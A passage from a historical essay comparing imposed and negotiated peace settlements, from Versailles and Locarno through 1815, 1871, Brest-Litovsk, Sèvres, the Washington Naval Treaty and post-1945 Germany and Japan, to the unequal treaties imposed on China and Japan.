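Germany soon fell behind on reparations, and in December 1922 the Reparation Commission declared it in default, with Britain voting against, according to a chronology in *The reparation problem, 1918-1924*. French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr on 11 January 1923. Germany stopped its deliveries to both countries and paid workers in the Ruhr to strike. It funded these payments largely by printing money, and its currency collapsed. In September it called off the resistance.

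This was the first large use of force between the former enemies after the treaty took effect, and the winners initiated it, as in many of the disputes that Maoz studied. It brought Germany back to negotiations but lost France the support of Britain and the United States.

| Date | Change | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| January 1923 | French and Belgian troops occupy the Ruhr | Unilateral, by France and Belgium |
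| August 1924 | The Dawes Plan lowers yearly payments and provides a loan, and France and Belgium agree to leave the Ruhr | Negotiated |
| October 1925 | At Locarno, Germany accepts its western frontier and the demilitarized Rhineland | Negotiated |
| August 1929 to January 1930 | The Young Plan sets the debt at 36 billion marks, and the Allies agree to leave the Rhineland by June 1930 | Negotiated |
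| July 1932 | The Lausanne conference cuts the debt to a final payment of 3 billion marks | Negotiated |
| January 1933 | Hitler becomes chancellor | |
| March 1935 | Germany restores conscription | Unilateral, by Germany |
| June 1935 | Britain accepts a German navy of up to 35 percent of the size of its own | Negotiated, by Britain alone |
| March 1936 | German troops enter the demilitarized Rhineland | Unilateral, by Germany |
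| March 1938 | Germany annexes Austria | Unilateral, by Germany |
| September 1938 | Britain, France and Italy agree at Munich that Germany may take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia | Negotiated under threat of war, without Czechoslovakia |
| March to September 1939 | Germany occupies Prague and then invades Poland | Unilateral, by Germany |

The Dawes Plan left the total debt unchanged but linked the payments to what Germany could afford. American banks then lent Germany large sums, which it used to pay the Allies. The payments under the Young Plan were worth 36 billion marks at the time, but with interest they would have come to 112 billion by 1988.

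As part of the same bargain, the Allies ended the occupation of the Rhineland more than four years early, and the last French troops left on 30 June 1930 (Office of the Historian, *Section I.—Western Europe (Art. 428 to 432)*).

In 1931 the American president Herbert Hoover proposed suspending reparations payments for a year because of the Depression. About six months before Hitler took office, the Allies agreed at Lausanne to give up more than 90 percent of the remaining debt. They made the agreement conditional on relief from their own debts to the United States, which they did not get, so it never came into force. Germany still did not resume payments.

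### Whether the terms were too harsh

John Maynard Keynes, an economist who had resigned from the British delegation in Paris, made the best-known case against the treaty in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919). In the chapter on reparations, he argued that the Allies had broken their own agreement. Before the armistice they had asked only for compensation for damage to civilians and their property, and Wilson had promised no "punitive damages". Keynes also thought Germany could pay at most about 40 billion gold marks, and that trying to extract more would ruin the European economy.

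Keynes's limit on what Germany could pay was only 10 billion gold marks below the combined value of the A and B bonds. By 1921 the Allies had given up on most of the sum he called impossible. The treaty was also milder than the one Germany had imposed on Russia a year earlier at Brest-Litovsk, which made Russia give up lands with 55 million people and most of its coal mines.

The timing of the Nazis' electoral gains is evidence against harshness as the main cause of the treaty's collapse. They won 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928, when Germany was paying reparations and was still partly occupied by foreign troops. They won 18 percent in September 1930, eleven weeks after the last of those troops had left, and 37 percent on 31 July 1932, three weeks after the Lausanne agreement all but ended reparations. If the treaty's burden had driven their support, that support should have fallen as the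 burden eased. Unemployment explains the pattern much better.

Keynes's defenders can answer that the damage took time to appear. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from 1930 to 1932, cut spending and raised taxes during the Depression, partly to show the Allies that Germany could not pay. In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021), Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues found that the Nazi vote rose more in places where these policies hit harder. Reparations may therefore have helped Hitler by encouraging austerity, even as the debt was disappearing.

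In another recent estimate, from 2010, the economic historians Max Hantke and Mark Spoerer calculated how much the treaty's limits on the army saved the German budget between 1924 and 1929. After subtracting these savings, they found that the treaty's net cost was much lower than historians had assumed.

### Whether the Allies failed to enforce the terms

The French economist Étienne Mantoux replied to Keynes in *The Carthaginian Peace*, published in 1946, after Mantoux had died in the Second World War. He pointed out that Hitler's Germany spent about seven times as much each year on rearmament as the annual reparations Keynes had said it could not afford. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a government can pay for tanks in its own currency, but Germany had to pay reparations in gold, foreign currency or goods the Allies would accept.

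According to Keylor, Marks answers this point by arguing that German tax rates in the 1920s were abnormally low, that the war had left German industry intact, and that the government could have raised the money at home. She also writes that after losing to Prussia in 1871, France paid nearly as much in two years, by a French estimate, as Germany did from 1919 to 1932, although France's economy was much smaller.

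Keylor also cites Stephen Schuker's finding that Germany paid no net reparations, because it funded its payments with American loans on which it later defaulted. That undermines the claim that reparations ruined Germany, but it does not show that Germany could have paid without the loans.

Marks identifies two mistakes in how the Allies ended the war. They never made the German public see that its army had lost, which made possible the legend that traitors at home had stabbed the army in the back. They also wrote strict terms without setting up the means to enforce them. She thinks avoiding the first mistake would have been well worth an Allied march through Berlin.

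Her argument about enforcement fits the dates better than the argument about harshness. Germany accepted the payment schedule in 1921 under threat of occupation, and it gave up its resistance in 1923 while foreign troops were in the Ruhr. Allied arms inspectors left in 1927 and the last occupying troops in 1930, and Germany announced conscription in 1935. On 7 March 1936 it began sending some 30,000 soldiers into the demilitarized zone, and nobody made them leave. The treaty defined this as a hostile act, but no interested state applied that article, according to the Office of the Historian's *Section III.—Left bank of the Rhine (Art. 42 to 44)*. *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland* (Watt, 1956) describes the episode as the turning point in France's effort to prevent a German resurgence.

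The early evacuation of the Rhineland probably mattered less than it seems. Under the original timetable, the occupation would have ended in January 1935, two months before Germany announced conscription. The treaty let the Allies stay longer if they still feared aggression, and return if Germany refused to pay, but governments that had agreed to leave early were unlikely to do either.

One weakness in the enforcement argument is that the Allies' reluctance to enforce the treaty came partly from its terms. France could not enforce them alone, as its occupation of the Ruhr had shown, and many people in Britain had come to agree with Keynes that they were unjust. A treaty that the winners think unfair is hard to enforce, even when the loser is weak.

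### Whether the treaty angered Germany without weakening it

A third view combines the other two. The historian Antony Lentin (2013) wrote that the treaty neither crushed Germany nor brought it back among the other nations. Marks agrees that the treaty did not crush Germany, and thinks the Allies left the country as Europe's greatest state politically, economically and potentially militarily.

In some ways the war had improved Germany's position. In 1914 it bordered Russia and had to prepare for war on two fronts. After 1919 the new Polish state lay between them, and several small countries had replaced Austria-Hungary. In terms of the loser's condition from bargaining theory, the treaty gave Germany a small share but did little to lower its long-run chance of winning another war.

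Hungary lost about two-thirds of its territory under its own peace treaty, and Hungarians resented the terms at least as much as Germans resented theirs. But Hungary was too weak to do much about them until Germany began changing Europe's borders in 1938, so resentment without power was not enough to revise the treaty.

Resentment also does little to explain when the break came, because it was there from the beginning. In 1929 the Nationalists and their allies tried to make the government repudiate the war-guilt clause. The Reichstag rejected the proposal by 317 to 82, and only 13.8 percent of the electorate took part in the popular vote that December. The government opposed the proposal even though it too rejected the clause, as every German government had. Most Germans apparently disliked the treaty but were not ready to break with the Allies over it.

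An essay published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, compares Versailles with the settlement after 1945. In 1944 George Orwell described reports of Soviet peace plans, including partition, huge reparations and forced labour, as "a super-Versailles" and guessed that the Soviets would not really want such terms. Both the Soviets and the other Allies did want them, and the harsher peace lasted. This supports Lentin's view that the terms of 1919 fell between two workable policies, a harsher peace and a more generous one, but the occupation of all of Germany after 1945 supports Marks's view equally well. The merits of a generous peace are harder to judge because no one tried it in 1919.

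### Locarno, a negotiated version of the same terms

The agreements of 1924 and 1925 were the closest thing to a generous alternative to Versailles. In *The Unfinished Peace after World War I* (2006), the historian Patrick Cohrs argues that they were the real beginnings of a peace settlement and that the Depression destroyed them. Marks dismisses Cohrs's criticism of Versailles as a complaint that the Allies did not treat the loser as a victor.

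The Locarno treaty allows a direct comparison of imposed and negotiated settlements, because it covered terms that the Allies had already imposed. In October 1925 Germany, France and Belgium promised not to attack each other and guaranteed their existing borders and the demilitarized Rhineland. Britain and Italy joined as guarantors. Germany itself had proposed the agreement, and it gained entry to the League of Nations and the withdrawal of Allied troops from the Cologne area. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Spirit of Locarno*, three foreign ministers worked out compromises during a five-hour cruise on Lake Maggiore, away from the press.

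When German troops entered the Rhineland on 7 March 1936, Germany broke both the demilitarization clause imposed on it at Versailles and the one it had negotiated at Locarno in 1925. The first had lasted sixteen years and the second nine and a half. Germany's consent at Locarno evidently did not make the terms much harder to break.

One reason is that the government had changed. Gustav Stresemann, the foreign minister who negotiated the Locarno treaty, had died in 1929. Hitler promised in May 1935 to keep the treaty if the other parties did, even though it was signed before he took office, but he may never have intended to.

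Germany's consent to Locarno did have some effect. Because Germany had signed freely, it could not dismiss Locarno as a dictated treaty, as it did Versailles, so it found an excuse for breaking the treaty. It claimed that France had violated Locarno by signing a defence pact with the Soviet Union. The other Locarno powers had rejected this argument in 1935, and France suggested taking it to the international court.

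Locarno also involved some coercion. Foreign troops were still on German soil, and they would probably have stayed longer if Germany had refused to deal. *Locarno, Treaty of*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that the German delegation opened the conference with a formal objection to the Treaty of Versailles. The delegation agreed to part of the Versailles settlement because this was the best way to change the rest.

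Germany never agreed to its eastern borders. *What's the Context* (History of Government, 2015) notes that there was no "Eastern Locarno", and that France instead signed treaties of mutual assistance with Poland and Czechoslovakia. Hitler's territorial demands in 1938 and 1939 were all in the east and south. This fits the idea that countries are less likely to attack borders they have accepted, but it fits equally well with Hitler having wanted land in the east all along. Germany also invaded Belgium and France in May 1940, despite having accepted its borders with them at Locarno.

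The guarantee was weak against a breach like Germany's. Under the *Treaty of mutual guaranty between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy*, as published by the Office of the Historian, the other parties had to help at once only if a breach was an unprovoked act of aggression and made immediate action necessary. Otherwise they had to wait for the League's Council to find a violation. In 1936 the Council did so within two weeks, but Belgium, France, Britain and Italy responded with proposals for talks. The British, French and Belgian military staffs did not arrange to meet until mid-April, more than five weeks after German troops moved in.

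## Other settlements after power shifts, from 1815 to 1945

German resentment, weak enforcement and Germany's remaining strength could each explain why the Treaty of Versailles failed. Six other settlements help to distinguish between these explanations. For each, the useful questions are who shaped the terms, how much the weaker side lost under them, what made that side comply, and how the terms ended.

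### Two peace treaties with France

In 1814 the powers that had beaten Napoleon gave France a mild peace and restored the Bourbon monarchy under Louis XVIII. Napoleon returned from exile within a year. After his defeat at Waterloo in June 1815, the four main victors (Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia) imposed a stricter second treaty. It cut France back to roughly its 1790 borders, charged it 700 million francs and put 150,000 foreign soldiers in the north-east for up to five years at French expense.

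Prussia had demanded Alsace, Lorraine and 1.2 billion francs. The British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, held out for less because he did not want to turn the French against their restored king. French diplomats took part in the talks, but the victors had 1.2 million soldiers in the country and settled most of the terms among themselves.

*Napoleonic Wars Reparations* (Hinrichsen 2023) puts France's total payments, including occupation costs and other claims, at just under 2 billion francs, or about a quarter of its output in 1815. *Making the French pay* (White 2001) calls these by most measures the largest reparations that any country has paid in full. White finds that they considerably reduced French output and consumption, but that France had the right incentives to pay. One incentive was that foreign troops would leave only when France had paid.

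In "Guaranteeing Security", published in *Securing Europe*, the historian Christine Haynes considers the occupation of France after Napoleon's defeat one of the most successful ever, because its commanders had clear aims, disciplined their troops and worked through French officials. In 1817, after a failed harvest, the Duke of Wellington, who commanded the occupation, proposed cutting the force by 30,000 men. The remaining troops left in November 1818, two years early. France then joined the great powers' regular meetings, but the four victors also secretly renewed their pact against it.

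Aaslestad, de Haan and colleagues (2020), in *Roundtable XXI-30*, a discussion of Haynes's book, point out that older French historians described the same occupation as a humiliation. Violence between soldiers and civilians peaked in 1817. But the French did not try to overturn the settlement by force, though they overthrew the Bourbons in 1830 and the victors let them. France next fought one of the four victors in 1854, when it joined Britain against Russia. In 1860 it regained Savoy, which it had lost in 1815, through a deal with the kingdom of Sardinia.

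In the next peace with France, in 1871, the new German Empire demanded 6 billion francs and also annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine, which had about 1.5 million people. Adolphe Thiers, who negotiated for France, got the sum down to 5 billion. He kept the fortress town of Belfort by letting German troops parade through Paris. Occupying troops again stayed until France finished paying, in 1873, ahead of schedule.

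The indemnity Germany imposed on France in 1871 was about as heavy, relative to the French economy, as the one imposed in 1815, and France soon paid it off. Paying did not return Alsace-Lorraine, however, and French nationalists kept demanding the provinces back. Still, France and Germany did not fight again for 43 years. Over roughly that period, Germany's population grew from about 41 million to 65 million and France's only from 36 million to 40 million, so France became less and less likely to win a war alone. The alliances made by the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, also kept France without a strong ally until the 1890s.

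Germany declared war in August 1914 over a crisis that had started in the Balkans. French resentment did not cause that crisis, but it had made France a ready partner for any enemy of Germany, and France's alliance with Russia left Germany facing a war on two fronts. The Frankfurt treaty scores well on peace duration, but that measure does not capture these effects of French resentment.

### Brest-Litovsk and Sèvres

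The Bolsheviks, who seized power in Russia in November 1917, wanted to leave the First World War and had almost no army left to fight it. Germany held the peace talks at its eastern headquarters in Brest-Litovsk. According to Schattenberg's *Brest-Litovsk, Treaty of*, Leon Trotsky, who ran Soviet foreign policy, wanted to move them to Stockholm, where Germany would have less power. In February 1918 Trotsky walked out, and the German army advanced and took Minsk within days. By then the terms on offer were much harsher, according to Gateway to Russia's *The Treaty of Brest-Litovsk*, but Lenin insisted on accepting them.

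Under Article 3 of the *Treaty of Brest Litovsk* (1918, reproduced by Seventeen Moments in Soviet History), Russia gave up its western lands, and Germany and Austria-Hungary reserved the right to decide their future. Germany had to keep hundreds of thousands of soldiers in the east to hold these lands during its last great offensive in France. Eight months after signing the treaty, Germany lost the war in the west. The armistice obliged Germany to renounce the treaty, and the Soviet government annulled it.

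The Treaty of Brest-Litovsk collapsed because Britain, France and the United States defeated Germany, the only power that could enforce it. Russia did not overturn the treaty, so it is weaker evidence that dictated terms do not last than people sometimes claim. Lenin had signed partly because he expected a revolution in Germany to void the terms before long, so the treaty depended entirely on German strength.

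Turkey itself overturned the Treaty of Sèvres, which the Allies wrote for the defeated Ottoman Empire and the sultan's government signed in August 1920. The treaty gave large parts of the empire to Greece, Armenia, France, Britain and Italy, and capped the army at about 50,000 men. But the sultan controlled little beyond his capital, which Allied troops were occupying. A rival government in Ankara, under the general Mustafa Kemal, commanded most of the remaining army and rejected the treaty.

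The Allies had sent most of their own soldiers home and left much of the enforcement to Greece. France made a separate peace with Ankara in 1921, and in September 1922 Kemal's army drove the Greeks out of Anatolia. The Allies and Turkey then negotiated for months at Lausanne. Under the treaty of July 1923, Turkey kept Anatolia and eastern Thrace, paid no indemnity and gave up its claim to the Arab provinces. Although the governments negotiated these terms, a separate Greek-Turkish agreement forced more than a million people to leave their homes.

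Turkey also had to accept demilitarized zones along the Straits, which link the Black Sea to the Mediterranean. In 1936 it asked the other parties to drop them, and they agreed at a conference in Montreux. That same year, Germany sent troops into the Rhineland without asking.

Most of the borders drawn at Lausanne still stand after more than a century. Negotiation may be part of the reason. But Lausanne also followed a clear military result, which Werner and Yuen link to lasting ceasefires, and Turkey had already recovered most of what it wanted. The terms of 1920 were suited to a country whose army had just collapsed, but by 1922 Turkey's army was much stronger.

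### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States came out of the First World War able to build more warships than any other country, and in 1921 it invited its main rivals to Washington to limit their fleets. The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain five tons each of battleships and similar large warships for every three allowed to Japan, with smaller shares for France and Italy.

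Japan had asked for a ratio of 10 to 7 because its naval planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack needed to be at least 50 percent larger than the defender's. At 10 to 7 the American fleet would be 43 percent larger, and at 10 to 6 it would be 67 percent larger. Japan accepted 10 to 6 once the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. The United States had an advantage in the bargaining because its codebreakers had been reading Tokyo's instructions and knew that Japan would settle for 10 to 6.

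The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors. Japan kept to it because it would have lost an arms race, and its navy already took nearly a third of the government's budget. By 1934 that threat had weakened, because the United States had not even built up to its own limits. Naval officers who had always opposed the treaty's ratio now prevailed in Tokyo, and in December Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal.

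Japan broke no clause by leaving the naval treaty, but the arms race that followed gave it a reason to attack early. By late 1941 its navy had about 70 percent of American tonnage, and its planners expected that share to fall to around 30 percent by 1944 because the United States had ordered a huge building programme. This is the commitment problem again, with Japan as the declining side. The negotiated treaty had held back a dangerous shift in power for over a decade, and it lapsed when one party no longer thought the ratio was worth keeping.

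### Germany and Japan after 1945

Neither Germany nor Japan had much say in the first terms of 1945. German commanders in the north-west surrendered on 4 May under a text, reproduced by ibiblio (1945), that gave the Allies the final word on its meaning and allowed further terms "imposed by or on behalf of the Allied Powers". State Department records show that American officials then drafted a policy for Germany as an agreement among the four occupying powers. Japan offered on 10 August to surrender if the emperor kept his position. The Allies answered that he would be subject to their commander, and in practice they let him stay.

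The terms imposed in 1945 were heavier than those of Versailles in almost every way. Germany lost about a quarter of its pre-war territory, some 12 million Germans fled or were expelled from their homes in eastern Europe, and the victors divided what was left of the country. Japan lost Korea, Taiwan and the rest of its empire, and American officials drafted Japan's new constitution, which renounces war.

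Some of the terms imposed on Germany softened quickly. Under the directive known as JCS 1067, the American commander there was to treat the country "as a defeated enemy nation" and be "just but firm and aloof", according to CVCE's *Directive to the Commander-in-Chief of the United States Forces of Occupation*. Its rules stayed officially in force until the middle of 1947, according to German History in Documents and Images. Under the economic restrictions, Germany could not build locomotives, merchant ships or aircraft, and malnutrition spread. *Truman Advocates Punitive Peace Plan*, a popular-history article, credits Secretary of State George Marshall with persuading President Truman to withdraw the directive.

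A milder American directive for occupied Germany, JCS 1779, replaced the original one, and Britain and the United States raised the limit on German steel output from 5.8 to 10.7 million tons a year. West Germany elected a government in 1949, and its creditors roughly halved its foreign debts in 1953. In 1955 it regained most of its sovereignty and joined NATO, the American-led alliance. In about 1948 the Americans in Japan switched from breaking up large companies to reviving them, and the occupation ended in 1952.

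The harsh version of the settlement lasted only two or three years in western Germany and Japan. Much of what has held for 81 years is a later settlement that West German and Japanese governments helped to write. In 1960, Japan renegotiated its security treaty with the United States, and the new treaty gave the Americans a clear duty to defend Japan.

West Germany and Japan both had total defeat, occupation, new governments, economic aid, alliance and a shared Soviet threat, so it is hard to say which of these conditions kept the peace after the Second World War. Some of the other losers of that war lacked one or more of them.

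| Loser | Total defeat | Full occupation | New government | Western aid | Alliance with a victor | Soviet threat shared with a victor | New war with the victors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes, but kept its emperor | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| East Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with the Soviet Union | No | None before it joined West Germany in 1990 |
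| Austria | Yes, as part of Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, neutral from 1955 | Yes | None |
| Finland | No | No | No | No | Limited pact with the Soviet Union | No | None |

Finland is the strongest counterexample to the view that peace required the full set of measures. It fought the Soviet Union, lost about a tenth of its territory, resettled more than 400,000 people and paid reparations in ships and machinery until 1952. It kept its own government and army throughout, and it never tried to reverse the result. But Finland had little hope of doing so against a much stronger neighbor, and peace with a country of Germany's size might have required more.

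*Total defeat* explains the first years best. There was almost no armed resistance in either country, although the occupation was then at its harshest and neither large-scale aid nor an alliance had arrived. Defeat did not change minds as fast as people now assume. In American surveys during 1945 and 1946, nearly half of the Germans asked called Nazism a good idea badly carried out. Defeat also cannot explain why peace continued once West Germany had a large army again in the 1960s.

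The two German states come closest to a test of *occupation* and *new governments*. Both had been defeated, were occupied by foreign troops and had governments that the occupiers helped create. In the east, the Soviet Union took away factories and railway track, and in June 1953 its tanks put down an uprising. When the Soviet Union chose not to use force again in 1989, the East German state disappeared within a year. In the west, American troops stayed mainly to face the Soviet army, and the elected government wanted them there. Occupation and a new government therefore kept the peace on both sides of the border, but only the western arrangement survived without the threat of force against its own population. This fits Lo and colleagues' statistical finding that the effect of puppet rulers fades.

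*Economic aid* probably mattered less than people often think. West Germany received about 1.4 billion dollars under the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe. That was less than half of what Britain received and about 28 dollars per person in total. Being allowed to produce and trade again was likely worth much more.

Alliance gave the losers protection and a voice, as Ikenberry's theory of restraint would predict. It also kept them under control. West Germany put its new army under NATO command and promised not to make nuclear weapons, so rearming gave it little ability to fight its former enemies alone.

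The *Soviet threat* better explains why the winners softened the terms than why the losers kept them. In 1947 Germany and Japan were too weak to demand anything, and the United States eased the terms because it wanted both countries on its side. After the threat collapsed, a united Germany of about 80 million people stayed in NATO, accepted a limit of 370,000 soldiers and confirmed its border with Poland. But West Germany had by then been in the alliance for 35 years, and nobody can say whether Germany would have accepted those terms without that history.

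Japan and Russia are a case where the terms were not later softened. The Soviet Union took the Kuril Islands in 1945, and Japan still claims the southernmost ones. The two countries have never signed a peace treaty, but they have not gone to war over the islands.

### The six settlements compared

| Settlement | Who shaped the terms | How heavy they were | How the stronger side enforced them | How they ended |
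|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1815 | Mostly the four victors | Just under 2 billion francs and some territory | Occupation until 1818, then a secret pact | Early withdrawal; first war with a victor in 1854 |
| Frankfurt, 1871 | Germany, with small French gains | 5 billion francs and Alsace-Lorraine | Occupation until 1873, then army and alliances | Germany declared war in 1914 |
| Brest-Litovsk, 1918 | Germany and its allies | Russia's western lands | German troops in the east | Void after eight months, when Germany lost in the west |
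| Sèvres, 1920 | The Allies | Much of the empire, and a cap on the army | Mainly the Greek army | Turkish victory, then a negotiated treaty in 1923 |
| Washington, 1922 | All five naval powers | Three tons of large warships for Japan to five for the United States | The prospect of an arms race | Japan gave notice in 1934; expired in 1936 |
| Germany and Japan, 1945 | The victors at first, later both sides | Territory, sovereignty and armed forces | Full occupation, then alliance | Eased from 1947; no new war in 81 years |

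These six cases are enough to refute any claim that dictated terms always provoke a new war or that negotiated terms always hold. They also show who undid each settlement, which a measure of how long peace lasted leaves out.

These six cases cannot show how often either kind of settlement fails. They are famous, and people tend to remember settlements that ended in disaster or in a striking reconciliation. Few lists include Italy's peace treaty of 1947, which took away its colonies and required it to pay reparations, and which caused no war. The cases are also not independent, since the First World War ended two of these settlements and produced a third. And every loser had recently been a great power, with the people and industry to become one again, so the cases are weak evidence about terms imposed on countries that had no such prospect for decades.

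## The unequal treaties imposed on China and Japan

In the mid-nineteenth century, China and Japan had little hope of soon matching the countries that imposed the unequal treaties on them. Japan got rid of the last important terms in 1911. In China, British and American consular courts lasted in law until 1943, a century after they began, and Britain kept Hong Kong until 1997.

### What the treaties took

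Britain imposed the first unequal treaty on China after winning the Opium War of 1839–42, which began when Chinese officials confiscated opium from British merchants. Under the Treaty of Nanjing, China opened five ports to foreign trade, gave up Hong Kong Island "in perpetuity" and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars. According to Chiculture's *The Treaty of Nanking and its Aftermath*, 6 million was for the opium, 3 million for unpaid debts and 12 million for the cost of the war.

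Later treaties combined several kinds of terms. Foreigners could live and trade in the treaty ports, often in districts they governed themselves. Fixed tariffs kept the duty on most imports at about 5 percent of their value, so the government could neither protect new industries nor raise much money from trade. Under extraterritoriality, a foreigner accused of a crime went before his own country's consul instead of a local judge. A most-favoured-nation clause entitled the country that held it to any privilege the weaker state gave another country.

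Western complaints about Chinese justice were partly sincere. American Foreign Relations' *Extraterritoriality China* mentions torture, corrupt magistrates and British refusals to hand over men accused of homicide. But Americans had readily accepted Chinese law because they did not want to disrupt their trade. They changed their minds after Britain won jurisdiction over its own subjects in a supplementary treaty of 1843, and in 1844 the United States obtained a broader version without going to war.

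British merchants soon thought the Treaty of Nanjing gave them too little, and Britain went to war again in 1856, joined by France. The Treaties of Tianjin (1858) opened more ports, admitted foreign diplomats to Beijing and let foreigners travel inland. In 1859 Chinese forts drove off the British ships that were bringing envoys to exchange the ratified texts. British and French troops then fought their way to Beijing and burned the emperor's Summer Palace. The Convention of Beijing (1860) confirmed the earlier terms, raised the indemnity and gave Britain the tip of the Kowloon peninsula, opposite Hong Kong Island. Russia had not fought, but it offered to mediate and gained the Pacific coast where Vladivostok now stands.

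Senese and Quackenbush expected an imposed peace to last because only the loser would want to change the terms. In China, the winners also wanted changes, and they got them before China got the changes it wanted.

Japan signed its treaties without a war. Townsend Harris, the American consul, used reports of British operations in China to press the government of the shogun, Japan's military ruler, for a commercial treaty. *The Revision of Japan's Early Commercial Treaties* (Cortazzi, Hoare and colleagues, 1999) describes how Japanese officials, who could not resist a strong foreign navy, signed it in July 1858. Britain, France, Russia and the Netherlands had similar treaties within months. Lord Elgin, who negotiated for Britain, added a most-favoured-nation clause, which Harris had overlooked, and moved cotton and woollen cloth, which Britain exported, to the list of goods taxed at only 5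 percent.

Japan taxed most other imports at 20 percent until 1866, when the Western envoys got it to accept 5 percent on almost everything. On goods worth 100 silver dollars, the government now collected 5 dollars instead of 20, so it needed four times as much trade to raise the same money.

The shogun's government fell in 1868, eight years after samurai killed Ii Naosuke, the minister responsible for the 1858 treaties. Many of the people who overthrew it had wanted to expel the foreigners, but the new government kept the treaties, with good reason. A British fleet had bombarded Kagoshima in 1863 after men from that domain murdered a British merchant, and ships from four Western countries had attacked the forts at Shimonoseki in 1864.

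### The most-favoured-nation trap

The most-favoured-nation clauses let a power gain new privileges through another country's treaty, even one it had drafted itself. Austria-Hungary had hardly any interests in Japan, but the British minister in Tokyo, Sir Harry Parkes, drafted its treaty of 1869 and used it to widen the foreigners' exemption from Japanese law. Britain could then claim the wider exemption for itself.

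The clauses also made it hard for any one country to give up a privilege. In 1873 the small Italian community in Japan seemed willing to accept some Japanese jurisdiction if its merchants could buy silk inland, outside the treaty ports. Suppose Italy valued inland trade at 10 if no other foreigners had it and at 3 if they all did, and valued its consular court at 5. Italy would gain 5 by exchanging the court for exclusive access. But the other powers could claim the same access under their own treaties without giving up their courts, and Italy would then lose 2. Japan would have opened the whole country to all of them in return for jurisdiction over a few Italians.

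Italy backed away under pressure from the other powers. When Japan offered Americans similar terms in 1878, the other powers announced that they would claim inland access but concede nothing on jurisdiction. That year the United States did sign a convention to replace the 1866 tariff (reprinted in HKinTexts' *Directory and Chronicle 1886*), but it was to take effect only once the other powers signed similar ones, and they never did.

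Japan got around the most-favored-nation clause by treating it as conditional. In 1888 it signed an equal treaty with Mexico, which let Mexicans live anywhere in Japan under Japanese law. The Japanese government argued that other countries could have the same access if their citizens also lived under Japanese law.

### How Japan revised its treaties

The American treaty allowed talks on revision from July 1872 but had no end date, so the old terms would continue if the talks failed. Japan therefore had to offer something or wait until the powers wanted a change for their own reasons.

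Its first attempt was the Iwakura Mission, a group of about fifty officials who toured the United States and Europe from 1871 to 1873 under the senior statesman Iwakura Tomomi. A warm reception in Washington encouraged them to open negotiations at once, but they had no authority to sign a treaty. Two of them went back to Japan to get it, and by the time they rejoined the mission, it had given up on a separate deal. The envoys learned that Western governments would not trust Japanese courts until Japan had changed its laws.

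In the 1850s Japanese officials commonly tortured suspects, and the country had no properly published criminal or civil code. In Cortazzi and Hoare's collection, Cortazzi and colleagues argue that if officials had treated British merchants that way, Britain would probably have retaliated and Japan would have lost more of its sovereignty than it did under consular courts.

Japan abolished judicial torture in 1879 and introduced a criminal code modelled on France's in 1882. It adopted a constitution in 1889 and opened a parliament in 1890. Some foreigners in the treaty ports responded with new objections. In 1881 the *Japan Gazette*, a British paper in Yokohama, complained that the codes did not provide for trial by jury, which it credited to Alfred the Great. In 1892 a former Yokohama lawyer told a congress in London that Japan could not be fully modern until it gave up the Japanese language.

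In the 1880s two Japanese foreign ministers tried to reach agreement with the powers by offering foreigners special protection in Japanese courts. Inoue Kaoru negotiated with all the powers together and agreed that foreign judges would sit in cases involving foreigners. His own colleagues and much of the public objected, and he resigned in 1887. Ōkuma Shigenobu negotiated with the powers one at a time and sought to limit foreign judges to the Supreme Court. When the public learned in 1889 of this proposal and of a plan to let foreigners buy land anywhere in Japan, conservatives were outraged, according to Shingetsu News Agency's *Kiyotaka Kuroda and the Unequal Treaties* (2023).

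On 18 October 1889 Kurushima Tsuneki, a member of a nationalist society, threw a bomb into Ōkuma's carriage. Ōkuma lost a leg, and the negotiations collapsed. The National Diet Library's *Treaty Revision* includes the draft telegram that told Japan's legations to explain the halt to foreign governments.

Ōkuma's terms were better for Japan than the existing ones, under which Japanese judges could not try foreigners. His opponents apparently minded the old terms less because a fallen government had accepted them under threat, whereas Ōkuma was about to put foreigners on Japan's highest court voluntarily. Their opposition also strengthened Japan's position, because later foreign ministers could tell the powers that a compromise over judges was impossible. By 1890 Japan had withdrawn its offer of foreign judges.

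Britain and Japan signed a new treaty in London on 16 July 1894. The *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation* ("The World and Japan" Database) ended the British courts in Japan and put the foreign settlements under Japanese local government. In return, British subjects could live, travel and trade throughout the country. Import duties on the main British goods rose only to between 5 and 15 percent. The new arrangements could not take effect for at least five years, and Japan promised to have its remaining legal codes in force first. British merchants in Japan strongly opposed the changes, but their government neither consulted nor informed them.

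Other countries wanted something in return for their agreement. France wanted concessions for its exports, and both France and Germany wanted their citizens to be able to own land. In 1896 an acquaintance told Ernest Satow, the British minister in Tokyo, that Germany would not sign until Japan ordered an ironclad and a cruiser from German shipyards.

The 1894 treaty had a term of twelve years, and either side could end it by giving a year's notice. Unlike under the 1858 treaty, Britain would now lose its fixed duties if talks failed, with nothing to replace them. In 1899, weeks after the new treaty took effect, Satow predicted that Japan would give notice as soon as it could and then sign no more treaties. He was right about the notice, which Japan gave on 17 July 1910, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty of Commerce and Navigation between Great Britain and Japan*.

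By then Japan had beaten Russia and was Britain's ally. Its foreign minister, Komura Jutarō, proposed raising duties on some British goods to three to five times the old rates, and he refused to fix lower rates unless Britain made concessions in return. Britain already admitted most Japanese goods free of duty, so it had little to offer. It promised to keep admitting the main ones free, and Japan reduced its duties on British cloth and iron. Either side could reopen the rates after a year. Some Japanese newspapers complained that Japan had made the real concessions, but Japan now had the right to set its own tariff. Cortazzi and colleagues suggest that it did not use that right fully because it wanted to renew the alliance and borrow in London.

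### Japan imposes the same terms on Korea and China

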